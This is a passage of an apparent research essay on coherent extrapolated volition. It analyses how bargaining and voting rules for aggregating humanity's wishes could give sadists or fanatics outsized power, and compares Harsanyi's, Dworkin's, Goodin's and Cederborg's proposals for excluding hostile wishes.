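| 1% sadists; 99% object to cruelty | 1% chance of a sadist's future | The objections almost certainly block the sadists |
| 20% care about created minds; 80% gain little from hurting them | 20% chance of a person who cares | The 20% can probably secure protection if the rules weigh strength |
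| 20% care about created minds; 80% put a high value on freedom to hurt them | 20% chance of a person who cares | Protection probably fails |
| 10% care; 90% are Arbital's "selfish bastards" | 10% chance of a person who cares | Protection fails by assumption |

Extrapolating everyone is safer than extrapolating one person chosen by lottery when the cruel are few and enough other people care. This is the case in the first two populations, where including everyone removes most of the risk of picking the wrong person. But it can be worse than the lottery when most people would gain from cruelty to someone who is not counted in the extrapolation, as in the last two populations, because it removes most of the chance that the right person is picked.

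Someone worried by the last two cases might want the AI to extrapolate only a person known to be kind. Yudkowsky objects that somebody would have to choose that person, and programmers from al-Qaeda would choose differently. He adds that even the best people might not be good enough, in which case they would need extrapolating too, and he sees no reason not to do the same for everyone. Habryka thinks almost any one person would produce a good future, but he still wants broad representation, partly to give people less reason to race for control.

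### More suffering without more malice

Tomasik, who cares a lot about suffering, a little about happiness and not at all about anything else, thinks CEV might increase suffering even if it worked as intended. He mentions people who want members of other religions to be tortured forever, but much of the suffering he fears would come from people with no wish to hurt anyone. Some want to spread life through the galaxy, some want to leave nature alone, and some might run simulations of the past that included vast numbers of insects.

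Tomasik estimates that Earth has about 10<sup>18</sup> insects, or 100 million for every human. If insects can suffer, copying wild nature onto many planets would add far more suffering than any sadist could cause on one. The insects would have no vote, and there would be no hostile wish for other people to block. The outcome would depend on how many people cared about insects and how much the rest loved wilderness.

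One commenter replied that people who want wild nature may never have faced how much suffering it contains, and that extrapolation would make them do so. Tomasik answered that some ecologists have thought about this suffering for a long time and still want to preserve nature as it is. The commenter also suggested that the AI could replace a simulated insect's mind with a model of its behaviour that feels nothing. Tomasik thought this might make the simulation more expensive or less accurate, and that people might refuse to pay for it, as they now refuse to pay for meat produced without cruelty.

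Tomasik suggested that an AI that turned everything into paperclips might lead to less suffering than humanity's extrapolated wishes would. Few people would agree that this made the paperclip AI better, since it would also destroy everything else they value. In an update covering 2013 and 2014, he still worried about what CEV might conclude but had become more sympathetic to its spirit. He had come to see cooperation as giving up some of what one wants in order to avoid getting nothing.

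## How the rule for combining wishes can give the cruel extra power

The parliament described on Arbital was meant to let a few people who care deeply about animals bargain for their protection. The same bargaining could let a few people who care deeply about punishment get some of the punishment they want, and the worse that punishment was, the better they would do in the bargaining.

### Why the delegates imagine a lottery

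The philosopher Bostrom (2009) first proposed the parliament, in *Moral uncertainty*, as a way for one person to decide how to act when they don't know which moral theory is right. The person imagines that each theory sends delegates to it, in proportion to how probable they think the theory is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the delegates decide. Someone who gives 10 per cent probability to maximising total happiness and 90 per cent to selfishness might donate part of their income to preventing human extinction and otherwise live for themselves.

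In an ordinary vote, the 90 per cent would win every motion and have no reason to give anything away. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Unknown to them, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never ends up following one that hardly any delegate supported.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea further. In its example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, while the other 60 object. Each vote for the pie seems to raise its chance of winning, so the 60 have a reason to offer the 40 a deal. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which nobody strongly opposes.

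They also argue that the parliament resists fanaticism. A theory can't gain influence by treating every decision as hugely important, because its number of delegates depends only on its probability. But delegates can gain influence if the others dread what they would vote for. This seldom matters much when the delegates represent one person's moral theories. As Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), it would be surprising if one moral theory a person believed in called for hurting another, whereas many people want to hurt other people. Parliamentary CEV gives each living person a delegate, so people who want to hurt others are represented in the bargaining.

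### What the fanatics can ask for

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a thought experiment in which every delegate represents one person's wishes perfectly. The delegates take a single vote on which AI should replace the present one, because a series of separate votes could leave them preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A tiny group of fanatics want the greatest possible punishment for everyone else, but they would trade a small chance of it for a large chance of a lesser punishment.

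If there is no deal, the fanatics will vote for the greatest punishment. The other delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, so they think this punishment has a small chance of happening. It is so terrible that they would rather accept the lesser punishment almost for certain, so they offer to vote for that one if the fanatics will too. The fanatics agree, and the lesser punishment wins with nearly all the votes. The fanatics could never have won the real count alone, but they get much of what they wanted because the other delegates feared a lottery that never takes place.

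The lesser punishment can still be extreme. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10<sup>15</sup> minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10<sup>15</sup> years. The others would still vote for this if the AI could think of something far worse.

A little arithmetic shows when the others have to worry. Suppose an ordinary person values heaven at 1, an empty future at 0 and hell at −*h*, so that hell is *h* times as bad as heaven is good. A share *p* of humanity wants hell for the rest, and everyone else wants heaven for all. If bargaining fails, each delegate votes for their own favourite, and an ordinary person expects

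(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*h*) = (1 − *p*) − *ph*.

This is called the random-dictator baseline because it is what people would expect if one of them, chosen at random, decided everything. Newberry and Ord dislike the name because delegates can bargain before they vote, but the name fits when the delegates fail to agree.

With *p* = 0.01 and *h* = 100, the baseline is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so ordinary people would prefer an empty future to a failed negotiation. The baseline falls to zero when *h* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 if 1 per cent of people are hostile. With one fanatic among eight billion people, hell would have to be about eight billion times as bad as heaven is good for the baseline to fall to zero.

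Greed gives a minority much less power than cruelty. If the 1 per cent only wanted everything for themselves, leaving the others nothing, the baseline would be 0.99, and the others would each give up at most 0.01 for the minority's votes. If the 1 per cent want hell, each ordinary person would give up as much as 1.01 for the same votes, which is 101 times as much and more than the whole value of heaven.

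A reviewer of Cederborg's 2023 post suggested a smaller example with cake, spanking and five people, one of whom is a sadist. Since *p* is 0.2, the baseline is 0.8 − 0.2*h* and the threshold is 4. If a spanking is five times as bad as a share of the cake is good, the baseline is −0.2. The other four would then rather go without cake than risk the draw, so the sadist can demand all the cake in return for not voting to spank them.

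In the six-country survey, between about a tenth and a quarter of respondents seriously favoured creating a hell. At those shares, the threshold falls to between 9 and 3. But they wanted hell for the wicked, so someone who felt sure of being spared and did not care about the condemned would have no reason to offer its supporters anything.

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection in a 2023 addition to the Arbital entry. He calls people with such wishes "spoilants", meaning that they sincerely want others to get the opposite of what those others value, rather than pretending to want it as a tactic. They gain so much power because the same resources can do far more harm than good. In his example, 1 per cent of people want hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. He concludes that this 1 per cent "can steal the entire future". He thinks this is more than enough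 reason to reject the random-dictator baseline, but he does not propose another. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### How much they would get

If a fanatic values hell for the heretics at 1 and heaven for them at 0, a baseline with a 1 per cent chance of hell is worth 0.01 to that fanatic. Any deal must therefore be worth at least 0.01 to each fanatic and at least −0.01 to everyone else. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) explains that the baseline rules out agreements that leave someone worse off than no agreement. The baseline also strengthens the bargaining position of whoever has least to gain from agreeing, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining agreements the parties will reach.

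That depends partly on how fanatics value lesser harms. On a scale of punishments from 0 per cent (heaven) to 100 per cent (hell), an ordinary person's welfare might fall steadily from 1 to −100. If the fanatics' satisfaction rises just as steadily, only a punishment of exactly 1 per cent is acceptable to both sides, and neither side gains by agreeing to it.

Other fanatics may care mostly about the extremes, so that a tenth of hell gives them only a hundredth of the satisfaction. They would insist on at least a tenth of hell, but the others would accept at most a hundredth. With no deal possible, everyone votes for their favourite and heaven wins the real count with 99 per cent of the votes, so fanatics who won't compromise get nothing. In the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg likewise says that the people who dominate parliamentary CEV are those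 whom the others can only just bribe.

Fanatics who are easier to please can do more damage. Suppose their satisfaction is the square root of hell's severity, so that a hell one hundredth as severe gives them a tenth of the satisfaction. They would accept as little as 0.01 per cent of the full severity, while the others would accept up to 1 per cent. Where the two sides settle within that range depends on the bargaining rule.

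One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, chooses the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. If each person counts equally and *s* is the severity as a fraction of hell, this means maximising

(0.01 − *s*)<sup>0.99</sup> × (√*s* − 0.01)<sup>0.01</sup>.

The table compares this with three other ways of sharing the gains, for *h* = 100.

| Bargaining rule | Severity, as a share of hell | Value to an ordinary person |
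|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people make a final offer | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| Nash solution, each person counting equally | 0.019% | 0.98 |
| Nash solution between two equal blocs, fanatics and everyone else | 0.37% | 0.62 |
| Fanatics make a final offer | 1% | −0.01 |

Yudkowsky's conclusion that the 1 per cent could steal the entire future matches only the last row. His figures show how much ordinary people would give up if they had to, but to get that outcome the fanatics would need to hold out for nearly all of that amount. The parliamentary proposal doesn't specify how hard delegates would bargain.

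The result gets much worse if a worse hell is possible, because the severities in the table don't depend on *h*. If hell is 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, 0.019 per cent of it brings an ordinary person's value down to about −0.9. If hell is a million times as bad, even the mildest deal in the table is worth about −99. Cederborg's conclusion therefore holds under all four rules if a clever AI can devise a bad enough hell and the fanatics will settle for a small part of it.

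A different baseline could prevent this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention each party's worst available outcome and "doing nothing" as alternatives. The first would be worse for ordinary people, because their baseline would be certain hell. With *h* = 100 and each person counting equally, the Nash solution would leave them with about 0.49. If doing nothing means an empty future, the same rule gives them 0.995, however bad hell could be. This assumes the fanatics think an empty future is no better than one in which heretics live happily. Some may think it is much better, in which case there might again be no deal both sides would accept.

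### Threats and sincere wishes

People who study bargaining have also looked for rules that don't reward threats, such as the ROSE value, from 2022. A threat here means saying you will do something harmful that you would not otherwise want to do. For example, a kidnapper may have no wish to kill the hostage and threaten it only to get the ransom. The kidnapper loses this advantage if the baseline reflects what people would do when threats could gain them nothing.

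Such a baseline does not help against Cederborg's fanatics, who would create hell even if nobody could offer them anything to stop. It would expose someone who was only pretending to want hell, but perfect delegates would already have done that. Resistance to threats might matter more before the extrapolation began. If people knew that hatred would bring them power, some might try to become hateful. A rule that ignored wishes acquired to gain power would remove that incentive, but it would still have to count hatred that someone had always had.

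A sincere fanatic's power comes from the imagined chance of ruling everyone. A bargaining rule can remove that chance, whether or not the fanatic is bluffing, by starting from a baseline in which nobody can hurt anyone else.

### A majority without the lottery

The delegates could vote without believing that a lottery will decide the outcome. A tiny group of fanatics would have nothing to bargain with, because everyone would know it was going to lose. But this would bring back the problem Bostrom's trick was meant to solve.

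*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* illustrates this problem with the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, which requires a rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a two-way vote. Cederborg imagines that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. That option would win every two-way vote by 51 to 49, so the AI would have to carry it out, even though the majority barely cares and the minority is terrified. Scott Garrabrant's version of the criterion for lotteries gives the same result.

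In ordinary politics, a majority with such a mild preference would probably not act on it. Persecuting half the country could start a civil war, and courts or officials might refuse to cooperate. A superintelligence could remove those risks. When delegates believe in the lottery, the majority also has something to lose, so Cederborg expects it to give up the plan at once.

With a bare majority of this kind, the plan would lose if just over 1 per cent of humanity changed sides out of pity, but a 95 per cent majority that mildly disliked one small group could survive many defections. Under the 2004 rules of coherence, the strength of the victims' objections would at least have counted, but a Condorcet rule uses only which option each person prefers.

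### One person against billions

The AI could account for strength of feeling by scoring every option for each person and adding up the scores. It would first need to put the scores on a common scale, since otherwise someone could gain influence by using bigger numbers. One method is to rescale them so that each person's scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. According to Newberry and Ord, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this was the most promising way to put different moral theories on an equal footing.

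Cederborg tests the rule on a man called Bob, who finds exactly one option acceptable and considers all the others equally bad. Suppose there are *N* possible successor AIs, and Bob gives his favourite 1 and the rest 0. His average score is 1/*N*. The variance is the average squared distance from that average, which is (1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*), or roughly 1/*N* when *N* is large. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or roughly 1/√*N*. To give Bob's scores a standard deviation of 1, the AI has to multiply them by about √*N*, which puts his favourite about √*N* points ahead of every other option.

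An ordinary person finds half the options good and half bad, and scores them 1 and 0. The standard deviation is a half, so the AI only doubles the scores, and the gap between good and bad is 2 points. With 10,000 options, Bob's gap is 100 points, as much as 50 ordinary people combined. To outvote eight billion people who all hate his favourite, his gap, which is √*N* for *N* options, must exceed 16 billion points. That takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> options.

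*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes AIs that give each person's delegate anything from 0 to 10<sup>20</sup> votes. Varying the number for just two people gives about 10<sup>40</sup> different AIs. Cederborg says Bob also wins under two related measures of spread. Kira has only three dinners to choose from, so the effect hardly matters in her case.

Bob need not be cruel, and it is hard to guess what such an unusual mind would ask for. But this method would give enormous power to a fanatic who insisted on one exact hell and cared about nothing else, whereas the parliament would give him nothing. If several people were as demanding as Bob and wanted different things, everyone else could only influence which of those people's favourites was chosen.

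A simpler scale would set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Bob would then count for no more than anyone else, and the terrified 49 per cent would easily outweigh a majority that barely cared. But someone whose worst option was hell would lose influence over everything else. With *h* = 100, the difference between heaven and an empty future would shrink to 1/101 of a point. If 1 per cent of people did not fear hell and cared only about owning everything, they could each gain almost a whole point and would narrowly outweigh the other 99 per cent. This could happen even if nobody wanted hell, as long as it was one of the options.

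### Only changes that make nobody worse off

Another way to stop fanatics from threatening hell to gain bargaining power is to forbid anyone to vote for it. The AI researcher known as davidad proposed bargaining from a random-dictator baseline in a 2023 post, *A list of core AI safety problems*. When Cederborg objected, davidad explained that the dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence, meaning changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hurting heretics would make them worse off than in that world, so the dictator could not choose it.

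Cederborg replied that no options would be left. Suppose nothing could persuade Gregg or Jeff to tolerate an AI that lets heretics go unpunished. They disagree about who is a heretic, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Any change that improves someone's life is then worse for Gregg or Jeff, so two such people among billions would be enough to rule out every improvement.

One commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gave a more hopeful example. Nine heretics and one fanatic can share 20 new cakes. Each heretic values cake and dislikes torture. The fanatic likes cake and the torture of heretics, but loses one unit of satisfaction for each cake a heretic gets. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets 11, nobody is tortured, the heretics are all better off, and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 units.

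This shows that hostile people don't block every deal if the others can compensate them. But the fanatic, who is one person in ten, gets more than half the cakes and would need nine just to break even. Although the Pareto rule removes the power to threaten torture, people can still get a larger share by being malicious.

Cederborg answered with a different Bob, who thinks an AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. This Bob would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide humanity's fate, however much cake he gets. The commenter doubted that Bob would keep this view under extrapolation, and suggested that the AI could build a successor that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to. Cederborg replied that building such a successor would also neglect the duty. The commenter estimated a 20 per cent chance that people like Bob would leave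 no Pareto improvements.

The commenter later accepted that Bob rules out every option if the comparison is with a world without superintelligence. He or she proposed comparing each option instead with a world where the AI already existed but did nothing, so Bob could no longer object to its existence. Cederborg then imagined a second man who shared Bob's morality but did not think that an AI that never acts decides anyone's fate. This man would prefer the AI's inaction to any action that left heretics unpunished. The commenter found him much less convincing than the first Bob but agreed that people like Gregg and Jeff would make it very likely that no improvements remained.

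People can also block every option without hating anyone. In another of Cederborg's examples, Intef and Ahmose follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once used the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which was later destroyed as well. Intef believes that anyone able to rebuild the older temple with the stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Each would rather see an accident destroy the stones than let an AI choose the wrong temple or leave the stones unused. If the AI does nothing, someone else's AI will accidentally destroy the stones and kill everyone. Whatever the AI does instead, at least one of the two men will consider it worse than that outcome.

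Whether humanity includes such people is a factual question. Someone who says today that no reward would be enough might think differently after long reflection, or when the alternative is everyone's death. But the Pareto rule gives each of eight billion people a veto, so it fails if even one or two never change their minds. Cederborg's conclusion that no options would remain is plausible but unproven.

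An AI with no permitted options would do nothing, which is far better than creating hell. Its builders would then be tempted to relax the rule until it allowed some option, and Cederborg expects people who can only just be bribed to dominate the result. In the discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems*, Cederborg imagines a bargain between two people. One considers half of humanity heretics and insists on punishing them. The other, Dave, is an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. The only deals they can both accept make life much better for half of humanity and much worse for the other half. If the world without superintelligence would be terrible for everyone, Dave might accept appalling treatment of the heretics, who have no say in the deal. Cederborg would instead give each person a say over which wishes about them the AI takes into account.

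## Proposals to leave hostile wishes out of the count

Cederborg wants the AI to ignore some wishes altogether. Philosophers and economists made similar proposals decades earlier, because utilitarianism has the same problem as CEV. Utilitarians prefer the outcome with the greatest total well-being, and many of them measure well-being by how far people's wishes come true. On that measure, a sadist who gets his wish is better off, and this counts in favour of the outcome.

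Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, illustrates the problem with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In a society of two people, the government could either give some of the richer man's money to the poorer man or let the poorer man, who would enjoy it, torture the richer one. If each man ends up exactly as well off under either policy, someone who looks only at how well off people are has to judge the two policies equally good.

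The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting every wish. He thought critics relied on far-fetched cases, since no actual Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang replies that the wishes need not be strong if there are enough Nazis and few enough victims. CEV would cover eight billion people, so extreme ratios are easy to imagine. If everyone else took mild pleasure in the torment of 1,000 people, there would be eight million onlookers for each victim. Even if each victim's suffering were a million times as great as each onlooker's pleasure, the total pleasure would be eight times the total suffering.

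Giving hostile wishes less weight only raises the number of onlookers needed to outweigh the victims. At a tenth of the normal weight, the onlookers would narrowly lose to 1,000 victims but would beat 100 victims by eight to one. Chang therefore thinks a rule has to leave such wishes out entirely.

### Leaving out ill will

John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, wanted to count people's "true" preferences, meaning what they would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the right state of mind to choose rationally. This is close to an extrapolated volition, though Harsanyi did not imagine people growing up further together. He accepted that some true preferences might still be malicious, so he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the count.

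His reason was that utilitarians help others out of general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't create a duty to help them hurt another. Liking a friend is a reason to help him move house, but not to help him beat up his neighbour. The friend still belongs to the moral community, though in Harsanyi's phrase "not with his whole personality". His hostile wishes are excluded, but his wishes for food, company and music count as much as anyone's.

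One objection is that Harsanyi assumes a moral theory before he starts counting. In 1953 he argued for utilitarianism by asking what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Such people would have some reason to count a sadist's pleasure, since any of them might turn out to be the sadist. Eric Rakowski, whom Chang cites, similarly objected that leaving out wishes about other people abandons utilitarianism's motivating idea. Chang answers that utilitarians can start from equal concern for everyone instead, and that ignoring contempt for others then follows naturally. With this answer Chang makes the rule consistent, but also concedes that it comes from a moral view and not from the wishes themselves.

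A CEV designer who excluded hostile wishes would face the same objection. The AI is meant to find out what humanity wants, but the designer would have decided in advance that part of the answer doesn't matter. Counting every wish isn't neutral either, because someone still has to choose whether the AI weighs strength of feeling and what happens if bargaining fails, and some of those choices give cruel people enormous power. The objection is a good reason to make as few assumptions as possible, but it doesn't show that a designer could avoid making any.

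Harsanyi's list also needs more precise terms. It includes resentment, but many players at Warwick who burned other people's money were protesting an unfair gift. An AI that ignored their resentment could miss a reasonable complaint, unless it separated their wish for a fair share from their wish to see the lucky players lose.

Harsanyi's rule leaves most kind wishes in the count. He treated sympathy for other people as part of what a person wants, although he left out impartial moral judgements. This distinction matters for a zealot who wants to torment someone for their own good, because if the zealot acts out of love for that person, the rule has no ill will to exclude.

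### Leaving out wishes about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a much broader rule. He would count only personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and leave out external preferences, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference. He might also want it because he despises black people, which is an external preference.

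Ronald Dworkin argued that counting external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, was a form of double counting. Suppose Ann and Ben need the last hospital bed equally badly, and ten healthy neighbours would like Ann to have it. If everyone's wishes count, Ben loses by eleven to one because he is less popular.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring the neighbours was a kind of undercounting. Each neighbour has one wish about the bed, and it would be counted once. Chang agrees that counting these wishes looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had used the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it.

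Dworkin's other argument is better. Utilitarians think everyone's preferences matter equally, whereas a Nazi wants Jews to get less of what they want because they are Jews. Dworkin argued that utilitarians can't count this wish as they would a taste for jazz, because it contradicts their reason for counting tastes at all. Chang doubts that this is strictly a contradiction. A utilitarian could argue against Nazism and still count the Nazi's wish, but would then have to make some people worse off to satisfy a theory the utilitarian thinks is false.

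This argument would also exclude more than most people want, because it rules out any wish that comes from a rival theory of justice, including theories far more appealing than Nazism. And it doesn't explain why Dworkin should exclude ordinary affection, which involves no claim about justice. To exclude affection, Chang appeals to a wider idea of impartiality, under which favouritism towards friends or one's own group should not influence public policy.

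Excluding all external preferences also excludes kind ones. Dworkin even excluded an ascetic's wish to live on less so that others could have more. Chang points out that a planner who followed this rule would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more, or to discourage environmentalists from recycling. Chang would count people's moral views about how they themselves live and exclude only their moral views about how other people should live.

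That proposal lets the ascetic eat lentils without interference, but it doesn't help anyone who depends on other people's concern. Under CEV, only the concern of living people protects animals and created minds. Dworkin's rule would ignore the concern of even the kind fifth of people on Yudkowsky's imagined planet, but it would fully count the others' wish to use their own computers as they liked. Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones, so his later view has the same problem.

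Dworkin's rule nevertheless works very well against hatred between living people. The zealots in parliamentary CEV could no longer bargain with a wish to punish heretics, because the AI would ignore it. But Chang notes that Dworkin never said exactly what a "good" is. If the satisfaction of seeing someone suffer is a good, then a sadist who wants that satisfaction has a personal preference, and the distinction no longer excludes his wish.

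### Laundering wishes from within

Both rules are open to the complaint that they overrule a person with someone else's morality. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) looks in a person's own wishes for reasons to disregard one of them. He thinks people appeal to rights too quickly when others have nasty preferences, because they treat a preference as just a ranking of outcomes and don't ask why someone holds it.

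Goodin compares two kinds of filter. An output filter rules out certain outcomes, as a right does, but still counts everyone's wishes about the rest. An input filter removes certain wishes before counting begins. He prefers input filters partly because counting a degrading wish insults its target, even if a right prevents anyone from acting on it.

Whether a filter applies to inputs or outputs also affects who gets what. The proposal to allow only changes that make nobody worse off was an output filter. In the cake example, it stopped the fanatic from voting for torture, but he still got 11 of the 20 cakes because he disliked heretics eating cake. With an input filter, he would be one of ten people who like cake, and an equal split would give him two.

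Several of Goodin's grounds for ignoring a wish resemble steps in extrapolation. People may choose badly because they lack information. They may also have preferences about their own preferences, as Carlsmith's Harriet does when she wishes she didn't want her co-worker to suffer. Sometimes these are only implicit, as when a man who wants his brother ruined also wants the family to stay together and hasn't noticed that he can't have both.

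Another reason to leave hostile wishes out is that people may agree to give up their wishes to meddle in one another's lives if everyone else does the same. Two rival sects could both gain from such an agreement. A sadist might accept it too if he feared other sadists more than he enjoyed hurting people.

These grounds respect the person most, but they work least well against the people a filter is most needed for. The coherent Caligula has no second thoughts about cruelty, no false beliefs to correct and perhaps no fear that others will treat him the same way. A sincere fanatic may think it wicked to tolerate heretics in exchange for being tolerated. An AI that used only these grounds would have to count the wishes of both.

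Goodin has a further argument that doesn't depend on what the person wants. People who decide things by adding up everyone's preferences have committed to taking everyone seriously, which limits the preferences they can count. This could exclude Caligula's preferences, but only the AI's designers made that commitment, so they are again applying their own principle to him, much as Harsanyi would.

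### A say over wishes about oneself

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* illustrates Cederborg's rule with Steve, an ordinary person who has no special influence over the project. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it qualifies as concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else whose wishes the AI extrapolates.

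Leaving out hostile wishes removes most of the fanatics' power in parliamentary CEV. Once the AI ignores their wish for a hell, the worst they can do is vote to keep everything for themselves, which gives them far less to bargain with.

The rule also avoids the deadlock that a veto for everyone might cause. Gregg's and Jeff's objections to leaving heretics unpunished would not count, because they are wishes about the heretics. Steve can exclude hostile wishes about himself, but he can't veto the AI's other actions.

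Some wishes about Steve are harder to classify. If he is a murderer, other people want someone to stop him, and he may not approve. The AI could still lock him up to protect them, because their wish to stay alive is about themselves, but it couldn't make him suffer only because they thought he deserved it. People might also disguise a wish about Steve as a wish about something else. Cederborg's Bob, for example, thinks an AI has a duty to punish heretics, and could say that his wish is about the AI's conduct. For the rule to work, the AI would have to recognize that Bob's wish is also about Steve.

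Cederborg thinks everyone needs this kind of influence because a clever AI would be good at getting around any restriction on how it may treat them. What the AI wants for Steve therefore matters most to him. He need not be selfish to worry about this, since a hostile AI could hurt him through anything he cares about. If the AI takes its goals from billions of people, Steve has only a tiny influence on what it wants for him. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that he then has no reason to expect it to help rather than hurt him.

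"No reason" is too strong. Most people in the experiments left a harmless stranger alone, so most people's wishes about Steve are probably harmless too. But a harmless majority doesn't guarantee his safety, because some ways of combining wishes let a small hostile group dominate. If the designers aren't sure they have avoided all of these, giving Steve a say over wishes about himself is a useful safeguard, though it is less clear that he needs it to be safe.

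In the discussion of *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg calls this protection necessary but "very much not sufficient". He worries that a future proposal might include it and still have a disastrous flaw that nobody has noticed.

### The man who cracks his knuckles

Cederborg makes a more ambitious claim, that no AI could give people this influence and still do what a group wants. His example is a different Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else would prefer that he stop liking it. The AI could change him without any side effects, and nobody would think it had violated his rights.

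*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* adds conditions to rule out the obvious ways to avoid the problem. Dave and the others agree about everything else, and they all feel equally strongly about his knuckles. They also agree that the group's will is to stop the habit. None of them has a view on whether people should decide such things for themselves or whether the AI should do what the group wants.

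According to Cederborg, an AI that leaves Dave alone isn't doing what the group wants. But if it changes him, it adopts a preference about him against his will, so it hasn't given him meaningful influence over such preferences. An AI that does what a group wants therefore can't guarantee everyone this influence. Cederborg thinks a safe AI must guarantee it, and so rejects every version of CEV.

The argument holds if one accepts his description of the case. It is also an objection to Yudkowsky's 2004 rules of coherence. Under those rules, billions of people would outweigh one man who felt no more strongly than each of them did, so an AI would presumably change Dave. The rules can't guarantee protection to someone who is alone in what he wants, because they depend on how many people want something.

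Real people, however, do have views about autonomy. One participant in the discussion of *Managing risks while trying to do good* argued that humanity's volition need not put the group's values before each individual's. People could want boundaries around individuals and small groups where their own values would have more influence, as they now have with homes, private property and countries. An AI that carried out this wish would leave Dave's knuckles alone while still doing what the group wanted.

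Cederborg replies that Dave would be safe only while the group happened to want boundaries, and wants Dave's protection to be part of the design from the start. Cederborg's analogy is that if everyone wanted nothing but cheesecake, an AI that does what people want would behave like one that maximises cheesecake, but they would still be different kinds of AI. The disagreement is about how far to trust other people, and the knuckle-cracking example can't settle it, because it is set up so that nobody cares about autonomy.

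The example also fits awkwardly with another part of his argument. Cederborg says a group has no will of its own until someone chooses a rule for resolving its members' disagreements. He compares a group and its members to a person and his cells. If a man wants to upload his mind to a computer and have his body destroyed, an AI that does what he wants will kill all his cells, and nobody should assume that what is good for the man is good for them. Likewise, an AI that serves a group may be terrible for its members.

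But if the group's will depends on the rule, a designer could choose a rule that gives each person the final say about their own body and character. Under that rule, the group would decide that Dave may crack his knuckles. Cederborg excludes this by stipulating that everyone agrees what the group's will is. He could reply that such a rule no longer describes what the group wants in any ordinary sense, but that dispute is mostly about whether to call the result CEV, which Steve has little reason to care about. Cederborg's modified parliament still keeps the delegates, the bargaining and the vote.

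Another participant objected to the comparison with cells. He thought nobody could extrapolate him alone, because what he wants depends on deliberating with people he cares about, who in turn care about others. He also said that he valued his own cells and would accept an upload only if it preserved the information in them. Cederborg conceded that he had been wrong about this man's feelings, but maintained that how someone's volition would affect their cells is a factual question. How a group's volition would affect its members is also a factual question, so the comparison gives a reason to check whether a group's wishes would harm individuals, but doesn't show that they would.

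### Five wishes

The rules differ on which of these five people's wishes to count. The sadist wants to hurt his neighbour for pleasure. The parent of a murdered child wants the killer to suffer, even if this prevents nothing. The zealot wants to torment an unbeliever because he thinks it will save the unbeliever's soul. The animal advocate wants farm animals to stop suffering. The tormentor wants to create new minds in order to hurt them. The table uses the original version of Harsanyi's rule and, for Goodin's, only the grounds that come from a person's own wishes.

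| Wish | Harsanyi: leave out ill will | Dworkin: leave out external preferences | Goodin: use the person's own wishes | Cederborg: require concern or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadist | Out | Out, unless his enjoyment counts as a "good" | Counts, unless he would disown it or trade it away | Out, unless the neighbour approves |
| Parent | Out | Out | Counts, unless the parent would disown it | Out, unless the killer approves |
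| Zealot | Counts if he loves the victim | Out | Out if he is wrong about the soul and would accept this | Counts if sincere concern is enough |
| Animal advocate | Counts as sympathy, but not as a moral judgement | Out | Counts | Counts, since animals are outside the rule |
| Tormentor | Out | Out, but the wish for a private computer counts | Counts, unless the tormentor would disown it | Counts |

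Three of the four rules exclude the parent's wish for the murderer to be punished, even proportionately, just as they exclude the sadist's wish. Many people will find this harsh. The parent's wish for other children to be safe could still count in some form under each of these rules, though under Dworkin's it would have to come from the people who want safety for themselves. But safety would not satisfy a parent who thinks justice itself requires the killer to suffer.

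Harsanyi's original rule would admit the zealot's wish as "concern", and Cederborg's might too. Extrapolation may remove the wish first, since the zealot would learn that torment doesn't save souls. But he may also believe that purity is what makes a life go well, whatever the victim thinks, and this isn't obviously a factual mistake. Cederborg says his rule works on any common-sense reading of its terms, and most people wouldn't call torture concern for the victim's well-being, though they might disagree about milder cases. In the discussion of *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg imagines followers of a strict religion who might want the AI to guide everyone's reflection until everyone shares the faith. The believers could sincerely regard this as the kindest thing anyone could do.

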